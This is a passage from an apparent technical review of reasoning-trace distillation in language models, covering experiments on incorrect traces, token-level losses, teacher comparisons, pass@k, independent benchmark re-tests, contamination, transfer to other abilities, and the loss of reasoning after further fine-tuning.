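Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan, tested the same idea on more models in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each. They then sorted the 48,000 responses into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones, and trained separate students on each set.

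On mathematics tests, students trained only on incorrect traces gained 94.7% as much as those trained on correct ones. The two groups' averages for general knowledge, science and code also differed little. For instance, a Qwen3-4B base model's score rose from 27.4% to 37.3% with correct traces and to 38.9% with incorrect ones. The pattern held with other teachers and on AIME 2026.

This agrees with the 2025 result and suggests even less harm from errors. But wrong answers come disproportionately from hard questions, which made better training material in the s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts experiments. The extra difficulty may have masked some of the harm from the errors.

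The students also improved on questions for which they had seen only wrong answers. The Qwen3-4B base model gained 21.5 points on these questions, compared with 23.3 for the same model trained on correct answers. A student that had memorised the content of its traces would have repeated the mistakes.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained only on questions the student could already answer at least seven times out of eight. There were 444 such questions for an 8-billion-parameter model and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one, each with many sampled traces. The gains nearly matched those from 3,000 random questions. Learning new answers therefore cannot explain much of the improvement, and they conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work.

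The result seems to conflict with the evidence that harder questions teach more, but this experiment compared easy questions only with random ones, not with questions chosen for difficulty. The traces were also much shorter than those in earlier experiments, averaging about 1,300 tokens, because Yu and colleagues had switched off the teacher's thinking mode. Hard questions may matter less for learning to write short, orderly solutions than for learning to recover from repeated dead ends.

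### The few tokens that carry the lesson

The toy raspberry example suggested that most of the training signal comes from rare turning points such as "Wait". Two of the 2026 papers found the same in real traces.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss on each token for a student based on Qwen3-8B. After training on DeepSeek's traces, the student had almost no loss on about three quarters of tokens, which were routine words and arithmetic that it could predict. Its loss was highest on words that open a new line of thought, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". Training lowered the average loss on a group of these words from 3.54 to 1.53, which means the student's typical probability for them rose from about 3% to 22%.

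Yu and colleagues tested what happens when training gives such tokens little weight. Some researchers have proposed replacing the usual loss for each token, $-\log p$, with $-p$, which makes the push on a token's score proportional to $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. In the toy example, this reduces the push on "Wait" (probability 0.01) from 0.99 to 0.01, but the push on "3" (probability 0.80) only from 0.20 to 0.16.

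Students trained on short, direct solutions averaging 426 tokens did better under the alternative loss, but those trained on full reasoning traces averaging about 9,000 tokens did much worse. These students also failed to stop, with a Llama student and a Qwen student each averaging more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 13,000 and 14,000 under the usual loss. Students apparently have to learn the rare decisions, including when to finish, to reason well at length.

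### Leaving out the middle

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that whether a gap in a trace does harm depends on where the gap is. They trained students on complete traces, on the beginnings alone, on the endings alone, and on both ends with the middle removed.

| Student and traces | Complete | Beginning | End | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
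| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 from s1.1 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

The scores are averages of AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and mathematics problems. Removing roughly the middle fifth of the text raised the average by 1 to 2 points each time. Solving one more AIME problem adds about 1.1 points, so it is safer to conclude only that the cut did no harm. Training on the endings alone was worst, particularly for the smaller students.

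Hwang and colleagues also compared this cut with other ways of shortening the s1.1 traces. Keeping randomly chosen steps lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's average from 73.5% to 70.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter student's from 63.9% to 58.2%. Having Anthropic's Claude condense the reasoning lowered the larger student's average much further, to 60.1%. A summary keeps the argument but removes the working, like the tidy solutions that failed in the 2025 experiment.

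These findings are more consistent with Li, Cao and colleagues' results than they first appear. A single cut in the middle breaks the sequence in fewer places than scattered deletions do. The middle of a long trace also tends to contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts. The damage in the s1 trial that truncated traces at 4,096 tokens had a different cause, since most of those examples also lost the final answer.

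The student's own reasoning still affects its answers. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek's three smallest students skip their reasoning, which lowered their accuracy on MATH-500 by about 10 points. The full R1 lost only about 5. Altering the students' internal activity at key points in the reasoning could also change the final answer.

### The same questions from two teachers

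The OpenThoughts experiments showed that a high-scoring model can be a poor teacher but did not explain why. For a cleaner comparison, Li, Xi and colleagues collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and had both DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answer each one. They used only correct traces, so the two training sets had the same questions and no wrong answers. They then trained four students on each set.

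| Student | AIME 2024, R1 traces | AIME 2024, gpt-oss traces | Five-test average, R1 traces | Five-test average, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5 | 82.0 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 70.6 | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Every student had a higher average score after training on gpt-oss's traces than on R1's, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and 21 for Llama. But R1's traces were easier to imitate, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss's. R1's traces contain more routine text, which lowers the average loss without teaching the student anything, so a low training loss doesn't show which teacher is better.

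Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label every step to find out how the traces differed. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new approach and 62% continued an existing one, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. After R1 proposed an approach, the next step proposed another new one 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students copied the habit of proposing one new approach after another, and those trained on R1's traces sometimes returned to approaches that had already failed.

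Two further experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random 10% of steps and retraining did little harm with R1's traces but noticeably more with gpt-oss's traces, whose steps depend more closely on one another. The group also ranked R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Training the Qwen3 student on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, and training it on the half with the most lowered the average to 56.2%. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem.

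Part of R1's disadvantage came from the limit on output length. Raising it from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens improved the score of the smaller Qwen2.5 student trained on R1's traces from 49.5% to 54.9%, although it still trailed its counterpart at the same limit. The very large gap for Llama also calls for caution, because DeepSeek's own student from the same Llama base scored 50.4% on AIME 2024. A score of only 20.1% with half a million traces from a stronger version of R1 suggests that this recipe worked poorly for Llama.

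The 2025 and 2026 papers agree that the student learns a way of working, and that errors in individual lines matter much less. They disagree about exploration. Li, Cao and colleagues stressed the value of examples with errors, dead ends and backtracking, whereas Li, Xi and colleagues found that frequent branching held students back. Both can be right if a student needs traces with some changes of direction, each followed far enough to show whether it works. The developer of a published model could therefore get a better student from a later teacher that answers the same questions in a more orderly style, even if that teacher has no more mathematical knowledge.

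### Older and newer students

The traces alone cannot explain the results, because the same traces have very different effects on different models. In the starkest case, Ye and colleagues trained two Alibaba models on LIMO's 800 examples. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained 47 points on AIME 2024. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, published only five months earlier, in April 2024, finished at 9.2%, so it gained at most 9.2 points.

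The two models have about the same number of parameters, so they differ mainly in their pretraining and Alibaba's later tuning. Ye and colleagues credit the better mathematical content of Qwen2.5's pretraining. If they are right, a model's age matters only as a rough guide to what it was pretrained on.

The model's generation had a much smaller effect in the half-million-trace experiment. When trained on the same traces from gpt-oss, the student based on Qwen3-8B averaged 8 points more than the one based on Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly smaller and about seven months older. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters within Qwen2.5 added 22 points.

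### Llama and Qwen students

Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight models on the same 17,000 R1 traces, and seven improved noticeably. Llama 3.1 8B gained only marginally on olympiad problems. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained comparatively little, so the gains did not consistently match model size or family.

Llama did better when trained on larger datasets. After 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces, the instruct version of the same Llama model was 17 points behind its Qwen counterpart on AIME 2024 but level with it on LiveCodeBench. The same Llama model scored far higher on AIME after training on NVIDIA's much larger dataset. The recipes differed in more than dataset size, but anyone who had tried only the 17,000 traces would have badly underestimated what this model could learn.

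Comparisons between model families also depend on where each student starts. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with correct traces, Qwen2.5-7B gained 11 points on an average of science, code and general knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.5. But the Qwen student was a base model that scored only 5.6% on LiveCodeBench before training, while the Llama student was an instruct model that scored 17.7%. Qwen's gain came from code and general knowledge, and its GPQA score fell by 3 points. Qwen probably improved more partly because it learned to present answers properly, which Meta had already trained the Llama model to do.

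### Small students

Long traces may not suit very small models. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compares ten Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. One comparison uses two teachers, QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short ones. Another uses a large and a small teacher from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 with 72 and 3 billion parameters. Students with up to about 3 billion parameters did not reliably benefit from the long traces or the larger teachers, and often did better with shorter, simpler reasoning.

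LIMO's very low score with a 3-billion-parameter student is consistent with this. Small models can still learn to reason at length, however. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, though it was trained on far more examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Small models seem to need more training and to reach lower final scores even with it.

### What pass@k measures

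These experiments bear on the dispute over whether distillation draws out an existing ability or adds a new one. Students learned from wrong answers, corrupted digits and problems already solved, which favours Yang's view that the ability comes from pretraining. A result from Li, Cao and colleagues, who repeated their distillation with LoRA, also favours this view. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. It is usually poor at teaching new knowledge, but with 7,000 traces it brought the AIME 2024 score to 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for full training.

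A more direct test is to compare pass@k before and after training, with a large $k$ such as 256. In the invented example below, three models try ten problems. The middle columns give the chance of success on one attempt.

| Model | 2 easy problems | 6 hard problems | 2 hardest problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 80% |
| Training A | 95% | 50% on three, 0% on three | 0% | 34% | 50% |
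| Training B | 95% | 50% | 10% | 51% | 100% |

The original model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts, so it has a 99.4% chance ($1 - 0.98^{256}$) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training A more than doubles pass@1 but lowers pass@256, because the model often solves some problems it rarely solved before but no longer solves others. Training B raises both pass@1 and pass@256, because the model solves problems that the original never solved.

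### Distilled and RL-trained models on this test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL behaves like training A. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva's undergraduate problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version within 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

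Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, and a version of that model trained by RL. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the original at every number of attempts they tried. They conclude that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

Li, Cao and colleagues compared one attempt by the distilled model with the best of several by the original, using the answer key to pick the best. On olympiad problems, one attempt by the distilled model did as well as the best of 2 to 16 by the original. The original model kept improving beyond 128 attempts, and models that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from distillation. So, given more attempts, the original model could already do most of what that distillation achieved in a single attempt.

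The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Li, Cao and colleagues did not measure how the distilled model would do with 128 attempts of its own. They also distilled on far fewer examples, 17,000 instead of 800,000.

### Objections to reading pass@k as a limit

An obvious objection is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On seven AIME problems the original model succeeded, but in fewer than 5% of attempts. Six of these were clear cases, and in five of the six at least one solution was valid. They found the same overall pattern in code, where guessing is almost impossible. This answers the objection reasonably well, though they checked only a few problems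 by hand.

The choice of $k$ is harder to defend as the boundary of a model's ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve everything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example, the original model might have a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt on the two hardest problems instead of none. Its pass@256 would rise only from 79.7% to 80.2%. The test cannot distinguish a missing ability from an extremely rare one, so when a distilled model appears to have gained a new ability, distillation may have made a very rare success common.

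Yue and colleagues also gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and report that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This strengthens the finding about RL, because the base models did better despite the handicap. But it weakens the finding about distillation, because some of the distilled model's advantage could come from reliably writing an answer that the checker can read.

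Even if the expansion is real, it is unclear what the student learned from DeepSeek's training set. The set's roughly 395,000 mathematics examples may have taught it theorems and standard techniques as well as new patterns of reasoning. The evidence also comes from a single distilled model. Testing a student trained only on problems it could already solve, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, would better show whether the expansion came from mathematical knowledge or from new reasoning patterns.

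The contrast with RL may not last either. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RL could eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model when its training tasks follow a planned sequence, or curriculum.

For someone using a model, pass@256 may matter less than pass@1, because one right answer among 256 is of little use without a way to recognise it. Training that makes a rare success common therefore adds practical capability even if it adds no new ability. Developers can still learn from measuring pass@k before release. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, modest distillation will probably make it solve that problem routinely. But DeepSeek's student outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts, so a low pass@k score does not show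 the limit of what someone else could train the model to do.

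## Independent re-tests: how well the gains lasted

Most of the scores so far come from the groups that trained the models, who tested them soon after training. A gain can last in three senses: the model may keep its score when outsiders repeat the tests or set new problems, improve at other kinds of tasks, or keep its ability to reason after further training.

The gains from trace distillation held up well on contest mathematics. But some student models got worse at following instructions and answering simple questions, and others stopped reasoning after a little ordinary fine-tuning.

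### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model scores 50% on AIME in a single run, and treat the 30 problems as a random sample of those the examiners might have set. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. For the difference between two such models the standard error is about 13 points, so a gap smaller than about 25 points could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same problems reduces this error somewhat, because they tend to find the same problems hard.

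By this standard, the 46-point gain of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is large enough to trust, but the 7-point difference between s1.1 and LIMO on AIME 2024 is not. Tests with more questions are more precise. The standard error is about 3.6 points for a score of 50% on GPQA Diamond and about 1 point for a score of 94% on MATH-500.

The error comes partly from chance variation between runs and partly from the choice of problems. A model that always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10, and solves each of the rest half the time would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Averaging 64 runs, as DeepSeek did, reduces this variation to less than 1 point. But the average still depends on which 30 problems the examiners chose, and only testing on new problems can correct for that.

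### Repeating the tests

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores depend on details that developers often don't report. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC23. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations, but a 30-problem test can hardly produce a standard deviation above 9 points, so the larger figures are more likely the gaps between a model's best and worst runs.

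Other settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which rules out the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Low limits on output length reduced scores, and instruct models did worse when the tester left out the chat format they were trained on.

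Scores also depended on the hardware and the testing software. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student varied by up to 6 points on AIME 2024 across five computing clusters, even though the researchers had averaged over several seeds. Tiny numerical differences between chips can change a single token, and the rest of a trace thousands of tokens long may then differ. Two common testing programs gave the same score, 26.6%, for DeepSeek's smallest student, but 22.2% and 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the s1.1 traces.

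A re-test is therefore unlikely to match the original exactly. Hariri and colleagues distinguish exact replay of a model's outputs from distributional reproducibility, which means that results agree statistically. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, and used ten for AIME when they re-tested published models under one standard procedure.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested DeepSeek's students, they got scores close to those DeepSeek had reported. The smallest student scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's figure of 28.9%. The re-test also helps to settle a disagreement about whether training on the 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos traces raises a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score. Bespoke Labs had found that it did, but the OpenThoughts team had not. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a rise from 12.3% to 20.3%, close to Bespoke Labs' result.

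Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's work in public, also tested the students. In *Reproducing Deepseek's numbers for MATH-500*, edbeeching of Hugging Face compares the scores of all six with DeepSeek's. The two largest Qwen students scored slightly higher than DeepSeek had reported, and the other four slightly lower. The biggest difference was for Llama-8B, which scored 85.8% rather than the reported 89.1%.

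Outsiders tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student the most. The Open R1 scores in the table below come from *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, which describes a model the project trained to match DeepSeek's.

| Tester | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 55.5 | – | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Open R1 | 51.3 | – | 93.5 | 52.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 | – |
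| Guha and colleagues | 51.3 | 38.0 | 88.0 | 33.2 |

In all three outside tests, the model scored 3 to 4 points lower on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek reported. Even if the whole difference is real, it is only a small part of the gain. Open R1 also reproduced the result of the training. Its own model, trained on 350,000 R1 traces, scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.8% on GPQA Diamond.

### The missing 16 points on GPQA Diamond

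The 20.5-point lead that Guha and colleagues claim for OpenThinker3-7B on GPQA Diamond is based on a score of 33.2%, which differs from the other two scores in the table by at least 16 points. Open R1 averaged eight responses per question. With 198 questions, a gap that large is over four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

Guha and colleagues' own results also suggest that 33.2% is too low. They tested AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which other groups had made by training DeepSeek's student further with RL. These models scored 52.9% and 50.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. If 33.2% were right, RL would have added 17 to 20 points. That is hard to believe, because most attempts to improve DeepSeek's smallest student with RL produced no clear gain even in mathematics.

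The most likely cause is a fault in one run, such as a token limit that cut answers short or a checker that missed correct ones, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which. With Open R1's score, OpenThinker3-7B's lead over DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond shrinks from 20.5 points to 1.3, which is within the error. Its average lead across twelve tests falls only from 12.4 points to 10.8, so the claim that OpenThinker3-7B is the better model still holds.

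### New contest problems

AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek had released its student models. Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same procedure for the old and new exams, so the gains on each can be compared. All the models below have about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
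| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Traces | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Traces | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Traces | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Traces | 53.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | – | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Traces | 52.3 | 39.0 |
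| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 30.7 | 7.8 |

Most of the distilled models scored lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but so did the models they started from, and the distilled models kept nearly all of their gains. DeepSeek's student was 32 points above its starting model on the 2024 exam and 30 points above it on the 2025 exam. Each of the other distilled models kept at least 80% of its gain, and s1.1-7B's gain was larger in 2025.

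The same student also did well on another new contest, the February 2025 HMMT. Guha and colleagues found that it scored 25.0%, compared with 2.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The gains also hold when a model gets several attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that s1.1-7B beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. On AIME 2025 the improvements were 11.9 and 10.4 points. The distilled model therefore solved some problems that its starting model did not solve in ten attempts, though ten attempts are too few to show whether the starting model could ever solve them.

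Two of the RL-trained models, Oat-Zero and LIMR, gained 7 and 10 points on AIME 2024 but did not improve on the new problems in AIME 2025. RL on top of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student was also disappointing. The gains of 10 to 15 points originally reported for OpenRS vanished in the re-test. DeepScaleR was the only model trained this way that improved robustly across tests, gaining about 8 points on each year's exam.

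Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on traces generalizes better than current RL methods. Their evidence supports this for the small open projects of early 2025. But R1, the distilled models' teacher, gained its ability through a far larger RL run. Among models trained without traces, Open Reasoner Zero was also an exception. Other researchers trained it by RL from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model, and it gained 16 points on both exams.

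The re-test also raised doubts about one distilled model, OpenThinker2-7B. It beat its predecessor by 15 points on AIME 2025 but scored lower on MATH-500 (81.6% against its predecessor's 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned their data to the tests they reported. The model might instead have trouble formatting or ending its answers, which could explain why it improved on hard new problems while failing more easy ones.

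### Had Qwen2.5 seen the 2024 problems?

The AIME 2024 problems were online for months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model's training data could have included them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 exam and 8.7% on the 2025 one, which is consistent with this. Random variation between runs can't explain the drop, because the researchers averaged ten runs.

However, the 2025 problems could have been harder, or have suited this model less. With so few problems, a 12-point difference between two exams is only about 1.3 standard errors. A better test is to compare models that did equally well on the old exam. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, s1.1-7B and Bespoke-Stratos-7B all scored between 19% and 21% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, the two distilled models scored 21.0% and 18.0%, each more than twice Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. If the new exam were just harder, all three scores should have fallen.

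Partial memorization of the 2024 answers would explain this pattern. It would also explain why RL helped LIMR and Oat-Zero only on the old exam, since rewarding right answers makes a model give a partly memorized answer more often. This evidence is indirect, and a more direct check would be to give the model the first half of a published problem and see whether it completes the text word for word.

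The contamination cannot account for much of the improvement from trace distillation in DeepSeek's student. If Qwen2.5 had seen the problems, its scores would be higher both before and after training, and the student gained almost as much on problems that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek could have trained on. A developer who tests only on the old exam could still misjudge the starting model's ability.

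### What training on mathematics does to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks, and tasks that need little reasoning. RL-trained models generally carried their improvement in mathematics over to other tasks better than SFT-trained models, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

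The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics examples. One student trained on long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, and another trained on shorter solutions the same teacher generated with its thinking mode off. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers. A third model trained with RL that rewarded correct answers.

| Test | Content | Before | Long traces | Short solutions | RL |
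|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
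| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Training on long mathematics traces raised the science score by 13 points, much as it had for LIMO. But the student got worse at programming, and its instruction-following score fell by 27 points. RL improved every score except instruction following, which barely changed.

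Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index. They take the relative gain on each test, average it within a group of tests, and divide by the average relative gain in mathematics. The individual scores are more informative than the index, which is very sensitive to low starting scores. The long-trace student's score on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, a relative gain of 541%. That gain accounts for the student's whole positive result on other reasoning tasks. On GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA, its average relative change was about zero, compared with +26% for the RL-trained model.

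Some of the losses may be due to how the models formatted their answers. HaluEval usually asks for a yes or no, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the marking software could not read most of the answers. The OlympiadBench result also suggests a formatting problem, because a student that had quadrupled its AIME score should not have become worse at other contest problems. Users would still notice answers in the wrong format, but that is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

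The long traces cannot explain the whole loss. The student trained on short solutions scored just as badly on IFEval and nearly as badly on HaluEval, which suggests that the problem was training only on mathematics. Long traces did much more damage than short solutions only on MC-TACO. DeepSeek may have included 178,000 general examples in its training set to prevent such losses, and NVIDIA recovered most of Nano's lost instruction-following with later training.

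### Reasoning where none is needed

To see how the training changed the models' choice of words, Huan and colleagues also asked them to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting. They then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token in the replies. The ranking had changed for 14 tokens in the RL-trained model's reply and for 158 in the long-trace student's, including many cases of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".

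Part of this difference comes from length, since a longer reply has more tokens that can change. Divergence from the base model's probabilities is a fairer measure. On IFEval, it was 0.283 for the student trained on short solutions and 0.019 for the RL-trained model. RL reinforces text the model already produces, which would explain why it disturbs other abilities less.

Their comparison of internal activity is less convincing as an explanation. On mathematics, the long-trace SFT student's activity moved more than twice as far from the base model's as the RL-trained model's did. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, where only the SFT student got worse, the two models' activity moved almost equally far (38.2 and 36.9 on the researchers' scale).

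This study and *A Sober Look* seem to disagree about whether SFT or RL gives more durable results, but *A Sober Look* tested models on new mathematics problems, while this study mainly used other kinds of task. This study's RL model also kept its gain on AIME 2025, perhaps because it started from a newer and larger base model than most of the RL models in *A Sober Look*.

### Factual knowledge, agent work and other languages

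Trace distillation does little for factual recall. The HeadQA score fell slightly after training on traces, and the results on Humanity's Last Exam are similar. Guha and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the exam's multiple-choice questions, and none scored higher than plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 12.7%. DeepSeek's student model scored 12.4%.

The large gain on ACPBench may not carry over to agent tasks, because the benchmark asks questions about actions and plans, such as what would follow from a given step, and does not have the model carry out a task on a computer. The student trained on short solutions improved as much as the one trained on long traces, so the gain did not come from extended reasoning. It more likely came from learning to give answers in the expected form. The OpenThoughts team built a separate dataset for real agent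 work, which suggests that exam-style traces were not enough.

There is little evidence on languages other than English. Training on LIMO's 800 examples raised scores on Chinese school and university exams by 19 to 57 points, but Chinese is a favourable case because Qwen's pretraining included a great deal of Chinese text. Open R1 describes its distilled model as primarily English. Neither *A Sober Look* nor Huan and colleagues' main results give scores by language, so they don't show whether a student's gains would carry over to languages such as Swahili or Bengali.

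### When further training removes the reasoning

Many people who download a reasoning model train it again on their own data, which usually has questions and answers but no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied how this affects four small models: DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B.

They used LoRA to train each model on chemistry questions with short explanations and answers, making three passes through the data. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 256 questions each from chemistry, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (EvalPlus). Besides accuracy, they measured the share of responses with valid reasoning, meaning a complete, non-empty trace that software could separate from the answer.

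The training data was missing the reasoning. One version also left out the markers that open and close the reasoning, while the other included them with nothing in between. This choice made a large difference for DeepSeek's Llama-8B. The table gives the percentage of responses with valid reasoning at the end of training.

| Training data | Chemistry | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
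| Markers left out | 0 | 58 | 69 |
| Empty reasoning block | 71 | 100 | 93 |

Leaving out the markers was the default for this model. Following that default would have produced a reasoning model that never reasoned about chemistry and often failed to reason about mathematics, although the new training data contained no mathematics. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, kept more of its reasoning when the markers were left out, so no single format is safe for every model.

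Accuracy alone can hide the change. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning on chemistry altogether, while their chemistry scores rose to between 50% and 57%. The loss was more costly in school mathematics. Let $v$ be the share of responses with valid reasoning, $a_1$ the accuracy of those responses, and $a_0$ the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

$$a = v\,a_1 + (1-v)\,a_0.$$

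After training with an empty reasoning block, Qwen3-8B had $v = 0.60$, $a_1 = 0.98$ and $a = 0.80$, which makes $a_0$ about 0.53. The model still answered nearly every question correctly when it reasoned, but only about half when it did not. The questions on which it did not reason may have been harder, but the result suggests that the training weakened its tendency to reason more than its ability to do so.

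This happens because the training loss trains the student to reproduce its examples, and in these examples the answer always comes straight after the question. The student can learn to skip the reasoning in the same way that it learns to write "Wait".

### Three remedies

Twist and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. Two keep the empty reasoning block but change which tokens count towards the loss. "Masked-think" leaves the empty block out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce one, and "response-only" counts only the final response. The third is trace distillation again, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writing reasoning for the chemistry questions.

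With all three methods, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept nearly all their reasoning in mathematics and programming, but their chemistry scores were lower as a result. Qwen3-8B's best chemistry score was 44% to 47% with masking and 55% with new traces. For Nemotron-7B, masking gave the better chemistry scores.

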